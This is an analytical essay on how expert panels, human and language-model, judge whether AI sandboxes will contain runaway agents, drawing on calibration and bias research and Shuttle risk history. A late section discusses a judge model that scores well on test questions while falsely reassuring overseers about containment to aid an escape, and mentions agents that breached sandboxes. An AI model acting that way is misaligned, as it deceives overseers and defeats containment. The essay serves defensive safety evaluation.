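People tend to set too narrow a range around their best guess, partly because they forget how many uncertain assumptions the guess depends on. The truth then falls outside their ranges more often than they expect, which is one form of overconfidence.

In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

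If the engineers had been well calibrated and had erred independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they judged the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all, which makes the experiment weaker evidence than seven independent misses. Slovic and colleagues summarise broader evidence of overconfidence, from studies in which diverse groups gave ranges that they were 98% sure of. The truth fell outside 20 to 50% of those ranges, instead of the expected 2%.

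A containment reviewer might say she is 98% sure that staff would take between 5 and 20 minutes to stop a runaway agent. If her ranges are like those in the experiments, the true time will fall outside them at least one time in five. If it is longer than 20 minutes, a developer that relied on that figure will have planned for too short a breach.

Engineers may get few chances to discover bias in their own estimates. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed papers that compared geotechnical models with measurements, and found that almost all of them had fitted the model after the event instead of predicting the result in advance. The engineers were satisfied if a model fitted in hindsight came within 10 to 50% of the measurements. An incident report that explains how an AI agent reached the internet is also written in hindsight, so even if every detail is correct,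 it doesn't show that its writers would have predicted the breach.

### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often analyse a possible failure with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure into its causes and those into smaller causes. Anyone who uses the diagram to estimate risk relies on its author to have included the important causes.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when important causes are missing. They drew a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw it with three branches missing. Everyone estimated what share of failures each branch in their tree caused. People who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all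 other problems". Students moved only a small part of it, so the researchers repeated the test on mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and sixteen saw one with branches missing.

| Participants and missing branches | Share that "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
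| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest by calling them almost as insensitive to omissions as laypeople. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 38% of failures to the three branches missing from the pruned version. Those who saw the pruned tree attributed 15.5 percentage points more to "Other", so they allowed for about two-fifths of what they could not see. Students with the same pruned tree allowed for about a sixth. Experience seems to have helped, though with only 29 mechanics the difference could be partly luck.

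Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the possible reasons why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs under (ambiguity), and count an ignition fault as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the reason, since a warning that the list is incomplete would help people who trust it too much, but not people who can't think of anything to add.

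In a containment review, a list of escape routes or pathways to catastrophe, such as the nine in Anthropic's first risk report, corresponds to the pruned tree. Adding a line for "other pathways" would help only partly. A short list may also make the total risk look smaller. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* advises engineers to treat a calculated probability of failure as a lower bound, because the calculation leaves out whatever the analyst ignored. This advice is sensible unless the analyst has greatly overestimated the probability of the listed causes.

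Leaving out causes of failure makes a system look safer, but memory can distort an estimate in either direction. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which laypeople estimated how many Americans die from various causes each year. They put deaths from botulism, a rare food poisoning, at 183 when the true number was 2, and deaths from diabetes at about 1,500 when it was almost 39,000. People overestimated dramatic causes that are easy to recall and underestimated less dramatic ones. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a reviewer might overestimate the chance of another attack by a swarm of agents and underestimate the chance of a slow data leak that nobody has reported on.

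### What the question puts in the expert's mind

The first number an expert sees can influence her estimate. In this bias, called anchoring, she starts from that number and adjusts too little. Rae and Alexander give the example of someone who estimates how deadly an hour of driving is, and then an hour on a motorbike. Her two answers will probably be closer together than the real rates. They cite a 1982 study of auditors by Kinney and Uecker as evidence from professionals, and warn that experts may anchor on early information or on opinions that others have already expressed.

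Organisers can easily supply an anchor without meaning to. Murray and colleagues gave the specialists in their malware workshop a baseline of 25%, and their estimates for early-2025 models were only 5 to 10 percentage points higher. This may have been a sound judgement of what those models added, or too small an adjustment from 25%. A second panel that estimated its own baseline would have helped to tell the two apart. A sandbox's breach rate from last year is useful evidence about its barriers, but it is also an anchor, especially if the new model is much more capable.

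The amount of detail in a briefing can also influence experts' estimates. Rae and Alexander report that experts give more weight to whatever the briefing covers in detail, when they should treat a thin description as a reason to be less certain. If so, a dossier with forty pages on network settings and one paragraph on the model's tendency to recognise tests would produce an estimate mostly about network settings. Fischhoff and colleagues found that extra detail in a fault tree had only small effects, but that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. How a dossier divides up the dangers may therefore matter more than how many pages each one gets. The study's published results for mechanics concern only missing branches, so it is less certain that splitting affects professionals in the same way.

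Two experts can also agree on a verbal grade, such as Anthropic's "low", without agreeing on the risk. Rae and Alexander review studies that found people differ widely in what they mean by phrases such as "medium likelihood" or "to be expected".

Replacing words with numbers doesn't solve this unless everyone answers the question in the same form. In an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor (1980), which Slovic and colleagues describe, groups of laypeople estimated how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it. Its typical answer was about 13,000, and the true figure was 16,250. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies. Its typical answer was about 760, which amounts to 131 deaths per 100,000. The form of the question changed the estimate by a factor of about 100. If an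 organiser asks one panel for breaches per 100,000 runs and another for clean runs per breach, their answers may not be comparable.

### Loyalty to whoever is paying

In American courts, each side can hire its own expert witness, and opposing experts often disagree in ways that favor the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such cases alone cannot show why. Lawyers may choose experts who already favor their side, or experts may become biased after they are hired.

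*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four case files on two standard instruments, a checklist for psychopathy and a test that predicts whether a sex offender will reoffend. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference between the sides reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts who assessed the same offender.

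Experts may show this bias while sincerely believing that they are impartial. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that an expert comes to feel part of a team, and then pays more attention to evidence that supports the team's position. After the experiment, Murrie and his colleague Marcus Boccaccini sent the participants the scores so that they could compare themselves with others. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for its article *Bias in the Court*, that when participants were asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, they typically named people unlike themselves.

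A containment reviewer may face stronger pressures than the forensic experts did. Those experts had known their supposed client only briefly and used instruments with scoring rules. A company's head of safety has colleagues, a salary and perhaps shares that depend on the model, and she has no standard instrument for scoring a sandbox. An outside evaluator may not be paid by the developer but may still need its goodwill to get access again. On the other hand, an employee will suffer if the company has a serious breach, whereas the verdict usually has little effect on an expert witness. We cannot infer from the experiment which of these pressures would be stronger.

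### What happens when experts meet

A group could correct some of these errors if a member who knows better can persuade the rest. According to the research that Rae and Alexander review, this depends on the kind of problem. One person can win over the group if everyone will recognise the right answer once somebody points it out, as with a riddle. When nobody can demonstrate the answer, groups tend to move towards the majority view or adopt that of the most confident or authoritative member.

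Following the most confident member of a group works well if most people already know the answer, but if most are wrong, the least confident member is more likely to be right. The group can't tell in advance which situation it is in. Even a demonstration can mislead people. In the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle based on a game show, people often find wrong solutions more persuasive than the right one.

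A containment review includes some questions that an expert can settle by showing her colleagues evidence and others that she can't. An expert might put a sandbox's chance of failure at 40% when most of her colleagues put it near 2%. If she can show them an open connection to the internet, they'll probably change their minds. If her concern is that the next model will be more inclined to escape, she has no comparable evidence, and they may persuade her to lower her estimate to 5%. Meetings are therefore likely to work better for checking whether barriers match their description than for judging what a model would try to do.

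The malware workshop provides some direct evidence that AI and security specialists can misunderstand questions, since two of its specialists misread one, although it wasn't designed to test this. Whether the other effects apply to them has to be inferred from studies of engineers, mechanics, auditors, forensic experts and students, and from general research on groups. Security specialists might do better than mechanics with an incomplete list, because attackers reward anyone who finds a missing route. There is less reason to expect them to resist anchoring or an employer's influence.

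### When experience deserves extra weight

Rae and Alexander would give experts extra weight provided that people understand the local causes well. This condition is met where an expert can work out what a system will do from its present state. Their examples include short-term weather forecasts, models of fires, and calculations of how a structure behaves under load. Experts' advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field govern the outcome, and smallest when it is unclear what the model should include. For example, scientists can estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet far better than anyone can predict how governments will respond.

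Experience improves people's estimates if they regularly learn how those estimates turned out. Otherwise, it may only make them more confident. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters, who regularly saw mortality data at work, judged mortality risks only slightly better than laypeople. When nobody knows the answer until after the estimate, experts lose their advantage over laypeople, and their ranges are narrower but no more accurate.

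The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Rae and Alexander also discuss a review of eight other studies that compared experts with laypeople. None of the studies measured whose estimates were more accurate, and they often failed to match the two groups by age, gender and education. They therefore provide little evidence that experts judge risk better than laypeople, and they can't show that experts don't.

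Weather forecasters seem to fit the theory well because they learn a result every day, but they also have good physical models of the atmosphere, so the accuracy of their short-term forecasts could come from the feedback or the models. Comparing the engineers with the mechanics roughly separates the two explanations. Geotechnical engineers understand how soil behaves but seldom test a prediction in advance, and all seven missed the height of the embankment, so knowing the mechanism was not enough. Mechanics learn every working day whether a repair made a car start, but that feedback did not prepare them for an incomplete list, and they still underestimated causes left off a diagram.

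Feedback on containment is also less complete than feedback on the weather, where everyone can see whether it rained, whatever the forecast. A reviewer learns about a breach only if someone detects it. She never learns whether a sandbox she rejected would have held, so nothing will correct her if she rejects too many. Her judgement of a firewall rule can still improve quickly, because an engineer can test the rule the same afternoon, but her judgement of whether a more capable model will try to leave can't improve nearly as fast.

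Some failures are so rare that experts will never get feedback on their estimates. Rae and Alexander point out that standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. They argue that an expert who says a system meets such a target is in effect endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if she gives a probability. An estimate that a sandbox has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year would then mean roughly that competent people built it and checked it properly.

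For the rarest failures, a numerical estimate seems to add little to an expert's endorsement of a sandbox, because the same endorsement would be just as reasonable for two sandboxes whose true failure rates differed by a factor of ten. This argument is less convincing for ordinary breaches, such as those that OpenAI's agents achieved during the September pause, because reviewers can compare an estimate with the result.

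Rae and Alexander would like experts to describe risks more and quantify them less. They worry that an elaborate procedure makes a judgement look more valid than it is, and can stop an organisation from noticing danger. But if experts only describe a risk, managers may interpret the description as whatever level of risk they prefer. It would be reasonable to ask experts for numbers when a red team or an audit can check them soon, and to prioritise their reasons when nobody can.

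### Training with feedback

Telling people about overconfidence reduces it only a little. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, laypeople decided which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of the 99% those odds imply. At a million to one, they were right only 90% of the time. Another group, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher on about a third of the questions, compared with more than half in the first group. But only 83% of those answers were correct, when at least 98% should have been.

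Practice works better when people see their results. Rae and Alexander report that sample questions with feedback reduce people's tendency to guess consistently too high or too low, and make them less confident, which is usually an improvement. The main doubt is whether this carries over to real forecasts, because most of the research used questions whose answers already existed. A developer could test this by asking reviewers to predict each month's red-team results, showing them how accurate they were, and checking whether their next predictions improve.

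### Separate first estimates

If experts write down their estimates before they talk, they can't anchor on a colleague's answer, and their errors can cancel out when the estimates are averaged. Suppose the true breach rate in a test is 4% and two reviewers answer 2% and 8%. Their errors average three percentage points, but the mean of their answers is 5%, which is off by only one. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, in which combining forecasts consistently improved accuracy and often beat the best individual forecast.

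The gain from averaging depends on having estimates on both sides of the truth. If the two reviewers had said 1% and 2%, the mean would be wrong by 2.5 points, the same as the reviewers' average error. Collecting separate estimates therefore does not reduce an error that the whole panel shares. Rae and Alexander think a discussion afterwards can help if members share their evidence as well as their estimates and listen to minority views, but they say improvement is not guaranteed.

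### Breaking the problem into parts

An organiser can ask experts for the chance that each barrier fails instead of asking whether the containment will hold. This decomposition lets different specialists judge the parts they know best and lets others see where the total came from, and errors in the parts may cancel out. But the list of parts may be incomplete, as with the fault tree, and experts may misunderstand which part they are judging. According to Rae and Alexander, the evidence on whether decomposition improves accuracy is mixed. They think it makes sense if experts have information that others lack. It makes less sense if people consult experts for their understanding of how the whole system fits together, because the organiser has already decided that by dividing it into parts.

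It is sensible to have the experts list the escape routes themselves. If two teams do this separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many routes both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so if it is equally likely to find any route, its 10 are about half of all the routes that exist. That makes about 20 routes in total, and the teams have found 16 of them, so about 4 are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same kind of route, which is likely if they trained together or work for the same company.

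### Assigned critics

*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that many forensic evaluators believe they can correct their own bias through willpower and introspection, and that they see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. If people notice bias more easily in others, it makes sense to have someone else look for it. OpenAI's training guidelines do this by requiring a dissenting report from a member of another team.

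In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, believing that they worked for one side was enough to change the experts' scores, so there is reason to expect such a critic to see the case differently. The same bias may make the critic overestimate the risk. The critic may also feel more loyal to the employer than to the role. Barrett and colleagues took the critic's role with DeepMind's safety case and found real gaps, but there was no measured outcome to show whether their verdict was more accurate than DeepMind's.

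A critic's objections are therefore more useful than the critic's number, because anyone can check whether a proposed escape route exists. If a developer also wants a number, it could give two reviewers the same evidence, ask one to defend the sandbox and the other to attack it, and have each estimate the probability of failure. If they answered 1% and 2%, their roles would have made little difference. A gap as wide as 1% to 30% would show that the estimate depends heavily on the reviewer, and that the developer's own staff could have given a very different one if they had worked for someone else.

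## How expert panels score on questions with known answers

An experiment designed to expose a bias may exaggerate how much that bias matters when experts advise on a real decision. Studies that use Cooke's classical model are a better guide, because each panel also answers seed questions, which come from its own field and have known answers, and the organisers score every member. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 such studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. Organisations have used the model for food-borne disease, nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Unlike an AI, a hazard such as a volcano can't try to get past the barriers around it, so even a good record in these fields would be only partial evidence about containment.

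### Most experts fail the calibration test

About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the test at the 5% level, meaning a perfectly calibrated expert would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of scoring as badly as they did. If all 530 had been perfectly calibrated, fewer than 30 should have failed, but about 400 did. In an earlier count of the first 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts passed.

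The test is fairly lenient. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth four times can still pass, with a calibration score of about 0.10, if the truth falls above her range twice and below it twice. But Calleo showed that the test can also fail well-calibrated experts when the seed questions are related, so the true share of poorly calibrated experts may be somewhat below three-quarters.

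The most common fault in experts' answers is overconfidence. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges typically do so only about half the time. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined roughly five thousand such ranges that Cooke and others had collected from expert panels. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies and between experts in the same study, so an organiser can't correct for it by widening everyone's range by the same amount.

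The differences within a panel can be enormous. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in the first 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Such a large ratio partly reflects how the score works, since it falls very quickly as misses accumulate. But even the top scorer was often not good enough. The table shows how often different ways of using a panel failed the same test:

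| Whose answers the test scored | Failures in 33 studies |
|---|---:|
| The member with the highest overall score | 7 |
| The average of all members' ranges | 18 |
| All members' distributions, pooled with equal weights | 1 |
| All members' distributions, pooled with performance weights | 2 |

The equally weighted pool passed in 32 of the 33 studies, although most of the people in it would have failed on their own. This is the most encouraging result for anyone relying on a panel, but it depends on combining the answers correctly. The pool is better calibrated largely because it preserves the experts' disagreement. Suppose one reviewer is 90% sure that staff would stop a runaway agent within 0 to 1 minutes, and another is 90% sure that it would take 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6 minutes, which both reviewers consider very unlikely. Pooling their full distributions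 instead keeps half the probability near each answer and gives a combined range of about 0 to 11 minutes.

Pooling experts' distributions also gives a better best estimate than averaging their medians. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200 whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

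Cooke and colleagues compared these methods on 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool. They call the second figure a 65% improvement, but it means that the error falls by about 39%. Pooling with equal weights already cuts the error by about 32%, and performance weights remove only about 12% of the remaining error. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of performance weights because it leaves out ten questions on which the performance-weighted median was exactly right. Even so, an organiser with little time would gain more from asking every expert for a full range and pooling the answers than from writing seed questions.

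### What performance weights add

The figures in the table overstate the benefit of performance weights, because the organisers chose the weights using the same seed questions they scored the panel on. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights on some of the questions and score the panel on the rest. In a study with ten seed questions, Cooke and colleagues used eight to set the weights and two to compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one. They repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averaged the results.

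Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the choice of weights made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about one time in five million. Two test questions provide very little evidence about a single panel, so the strength of the evidence comes from the number of studies. The method's inventor and his co-authors produced much of this evidence, but they have published the data for others to check.

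The advantage of performance weights over equal weights is smaller than it first looked. In the first 33 studies, the combined score was typically 3.4 times as high with performance weights when researchers tested both methods on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high in cross-validation. The advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. Over the 49 studies, the average calibration score in cross-validation was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5.

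Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. If a manager is deciding how many staff to keep on call to stop a runaway agent, a range half as wide is very useful. If she mainly worries about a breach lasting longer than anyone expected, she may prefer the equally weighted panel, because its wider range is less likely to exclude the breach's actual length.

A company that runs only one panel also can't expect to get the typical result. In the first 33 studies, the ratio of the two combined scores ranged from 0.44, where performance weights did much worse, to about 7.5. The best predictor of a high ratio was how well calibrated the best expert was. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference, so performance weighting can gain little from a large panel if nobody on it is well calibrated.

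The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. The organisers might have relied on a different expert if they had asked slightly different questions.

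Earlier cross-validation studies disagreed about whether performance weights help. Colson and Cooke describe a 2008 test by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

These tests left out one seed question at a time. Cooke argues that this is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly. His example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. They did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and together they give the correct 50%. If a researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, and the first expert gets four times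 as much weight as the second. The panel's chance of heads rises to 68%, and the researcher then tests it on the omitted tail, to which it gives only 32%. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, but the objection is a good one, and it explains why Colson and Cooke preferred to leave out a fifth of the questions.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

All of this evidence concerns seed questions, because organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they convened the panel for. Cross-validation shows that people who do well on some seed questions also tend to do well on others. Researchers have long disputed whether they also do better on the real question.

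The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a valid measure of an expert's knowledge of the subject. As Rae and Alexander summarise the objection, success on seed questions depends largely on skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject may outscore a more accurate but overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think experts would lose their calibration on the real question.

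A containment panel could easily include both kinds of expert. Suppose a network engineer knows a company's sandbox in detail but gives very narrow ranges, and a forecaster who has never seen it gives wide ranges based on how often similar barriers have failed. The forecaster would probably receive nearly all the weight. If the engineer knows that somebody left a connection open last week, the panel's estimate would barely reflect the most important fact. The organiser could reduce this problem by having the experts share what they know before their final estimates, as the IDEA protocol does. The forecaster would then know about the connection, and the weights would affect only how the panel turns that knowledge into probabilities.

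The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke complained that his critics had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), stating in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will show whether weighting experts unequally is useful.

Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether differences in experts' scores are just luck. For each panel, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions. Twenty did, because real panels contain some people who are consistently good, while shuffling spreads their good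 answers among everyone else. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

A persistent difference between experts can still be too small to be useful. In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang found that experts varied less than questions, and less than the random variation in the true values. They concluded that screening experts with seed questions would probably have limited benefits. Shi-Woei Lin also co-wrote the study with Bier, which supported giving experts different weights. Both findings can hold if experts really do differ but a short test often ranks them wrongly because of which questions it happens to contain.

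On balance, the evidence supports Cooke's claim that calibration carries over from one question to similar ones, but does not establish that it carries over to questions of a different kind. For containment, a reviewer's score on last year's red-team results is probably a good guide to the reliability of her estimate for next month's, if the model and the sandbox have changed little. If the model is far more capable, knowing what it might do is a bigger difficulty than expressing uncertainty.

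AI companies could run the kind of experiment that Bolger and Rowe want, because red-team results come much sooner than evidence about nuclear accidents. Before each exercise, a company would record its reviewers' estimates and combine them once with equal weights and once with performance weights. If performance weights did better as often as they did in cross-validation, they would have roughly a three in four chance of doing better in at least ten of a dozen independent exercises. If the weights made no difference, that would happen only about 2% of the time.

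### Computing professionals and security specialists

Many of the people who judge containment come from computing, and experience in computing doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and a novice on the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain the true value, but they were also narrower, which made them less likely to. The two effects cancelled out, leaving experts just as overconfident as novices.

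Suppose, for example, that a novice's estimates of a breach rate are typically wrong by 20 percentage points and an expert's by 10, with errors that follow a bell curve. Both give ranges that they say have a 90% chance of containing the true rate. If the novice's ranges extend 13.5 points on either side of her estimate and the expert's extend 6.7, each will contain the true rate only half the time. The expert's answers are much more useful, but both people would have to make their ranges about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90% of the time. An equally overconfident engineer who says that a red team will succeed in 4 to 8% of its attempts should have said about 1 to 11%.

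In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. A manager assessing containment will probably make the same mistake and take an engineer's narrow range as a sign of knowledge. The engineer's best estimate is likely to be closer to the truth than a novice's, but the range is no safer to rely on.

Computer security specialists also disagree widely. In the malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues, two groups of AI and security specialists read the same material and answered the same questions. Their estimates of a criminal group's chance of success with AI help differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one group's were consistently lower. Both groups thought that a model able to solve harder tasks would help criminals more, but they disagreed on the size of the effect. No one has measured the true rates, so we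 don't know whether either group was close to them, but at least one was not.

The groups were small, and a different mix of people might have narrowed the gap. A company that asks only one small group whether its sandbox is adequate cannot see such a gap. It could ask a second group that has no contact with the first, and treat the difference between their answers as the minimum for its own uncertainty.

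### Panels made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz wanted to avoid the cost and delay of human panels, so they gave five copies of one language model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They took the copies through a Delphi process in which another copy summarised the group's answers. Repeating the malware workshop this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

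The main test effectively used seed questions. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks, showed the panel the other agents' scores with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the missing score. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The panels' small average errors, mentioned earlier, are stronger evidence of accuracy, because a panel that was always exactly 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-5.1's average error rose from 4.5 points to 18.9 when it had to state scores on one set of tasks without seeing any others, so the models weren't simply remembering published results.

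Estimating one missing score from many similar ones is easier than answering most questions about containment. Lorenz and Fritz found that model panels' estimates were close to those of human experts near a known baseline and moved away from them as the questions required more extrapolation. In one case, the panels estimated how many criminal groups would carry out a type of ransomware attack if they had a very capable AI system, given a baseline of 10 without AI. Nine human experts gave a median of 30 and GPT-5.1 gave 27, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave 175. A reviewer judging a sandbox for the next, more capable model has to do this kind of extrapolation.

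A panel of five copies of the same model also provides much less than five independent opinions, because telling a copy that it is a malware analyst does not give it a malware analyst's experience. Lorenz and Fritz found that first estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles given to the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the copies saw the summary, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed.

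The effect of such dependence is easy to calculate. If the errors of every pair of panellists have the same correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ panellists is as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, five panellists are worth about 1.09 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.11. The organiser can estimate the correlation only by checking the copies' errors on questions with known answers.

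Most copies of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 made the same error on one of the ransomware questions. The briefing said that victims who pay a ransom pay $550,000 on average, and that 30% of victims pay. The researchers wanted an estimate of the average payment among victims who pay when the attackers have AI help. Four of the five copies of each model instead multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The human experts all understood the question as intended.

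Discussion then made the Claude panel's estimates worse. Only one copy had answered the intended question, and its first estimate was $575,000. After seeing in the summary that this was far above the others, it lowered its estimate to $275,000. A majority can also mislead people, but a human panel is less likely to start with four members who have made the same mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy's first estimate was close to $550,000.

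Using models from different companies would help only where their errors differ, and in this case two companies' models made the same mistake. Both models also estimated that melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by about 65 millimetres by 2050 if the planet warmed quickly, while the human experts' median estimate was 120. Nobody knows yet which is closer, but the models probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence for the lower figure.

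Barrett and colleagues used a similar panel to estimate the probability that individual claims in a safety case are true. They argue that this makes the numbers easier to reproduce and potentially more transparent than human experts' estimates, because an outsider can run the same panel again. This helps an auditor who suspects that a developer made up a convenient figure. But the same model can give the same wrong estimate twice, so reproducing a number doesn't show that it is accurate. A developer could also rerun the panel with slightly different wording until it got a result it liked, so an auditor should ask for a record of every run.

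### When a model judges a container for its own kind

If a company used such a panel to ask its latest model whether the sandbox for that model, or for its successor, is adequate, the model would be closely related to the system the sandbox has to hold. This would still be the most tempting use of the panel, because the model may know more about computer security than most of the staff.

Even if the judge and the contained model share a blind spot, the model may find an escape route that the judge missed, because it may search much harder. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw each time it examines the sandbox. A panel of five copies, each examining it once, would miss the flaw 99.5% of the time and report that the sandbox looked sound. If the model examined the sandbox in each of 10,000 training runs, it would almost certainly find the flaw, and a more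 skilled successor might find it on the first day.

A worse possibility is that the judge is a model with a motive to help the contained model escape. Seed questions would give little protection against this, because the judge could answer them as well as it can, earning a high weight without hindering an escape, and then give false reassurance about the containment itself. Cooke's reply to Bolger and Rowe assumes that an expert has no reason to treat the real question differently from the test questions. This is usually reasonable for a volcanologist, but a developer can't assume it of a system whose intentions are in doubt. Copies of the model would probably share the motive, so their agreement wouldn't be reassuring either.

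Using an older model as the judge would reduce the second problem, because a less capable model is less able to carry out such a plan. But it would also have less information about what the newer model can do, so the developer would have a more trustworthy but less skilled judge.

A model that nobody fully trusts can still help by looking for flaws, as OpenAI's agents did during the September pause. As with a human critic, an engineer can check any escape route the model reports, but has nothing to test if it reports none.

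## Safety estimates for reactors, spacecraft and laboratories, and what followed

Red-team exercises can test experts' judgement only on failures frequent enough to measure. Other industries have estimated the chance of rare disasters and then operated for decades, so some of their estimates can be compared with what happened. The Space Shuttle is the clearest case, because NASA flew it 135 times and its managers' and engineers' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of about a thousand.

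### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigating commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

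NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68: Challenger, and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing two or more over that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate of the risk, and 39% by the engineers' estimate.

This comparison favours the engineers, because Feynman collected their estimates after Challenger. The 110 flights that followed are a fairer test, and NASA lost one Shuttle in them. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 implies 1.1 losses over those flights, while the managers' figure implies about a 1 in 900 chance of any loss at all. NASA had redesigned the booster joints by then, so the later flights were probably somewhat safer. One loss is reasonably consistent with any rate from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000. The later flights are therefore strong evidence against the managers' figure, but they don't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right.

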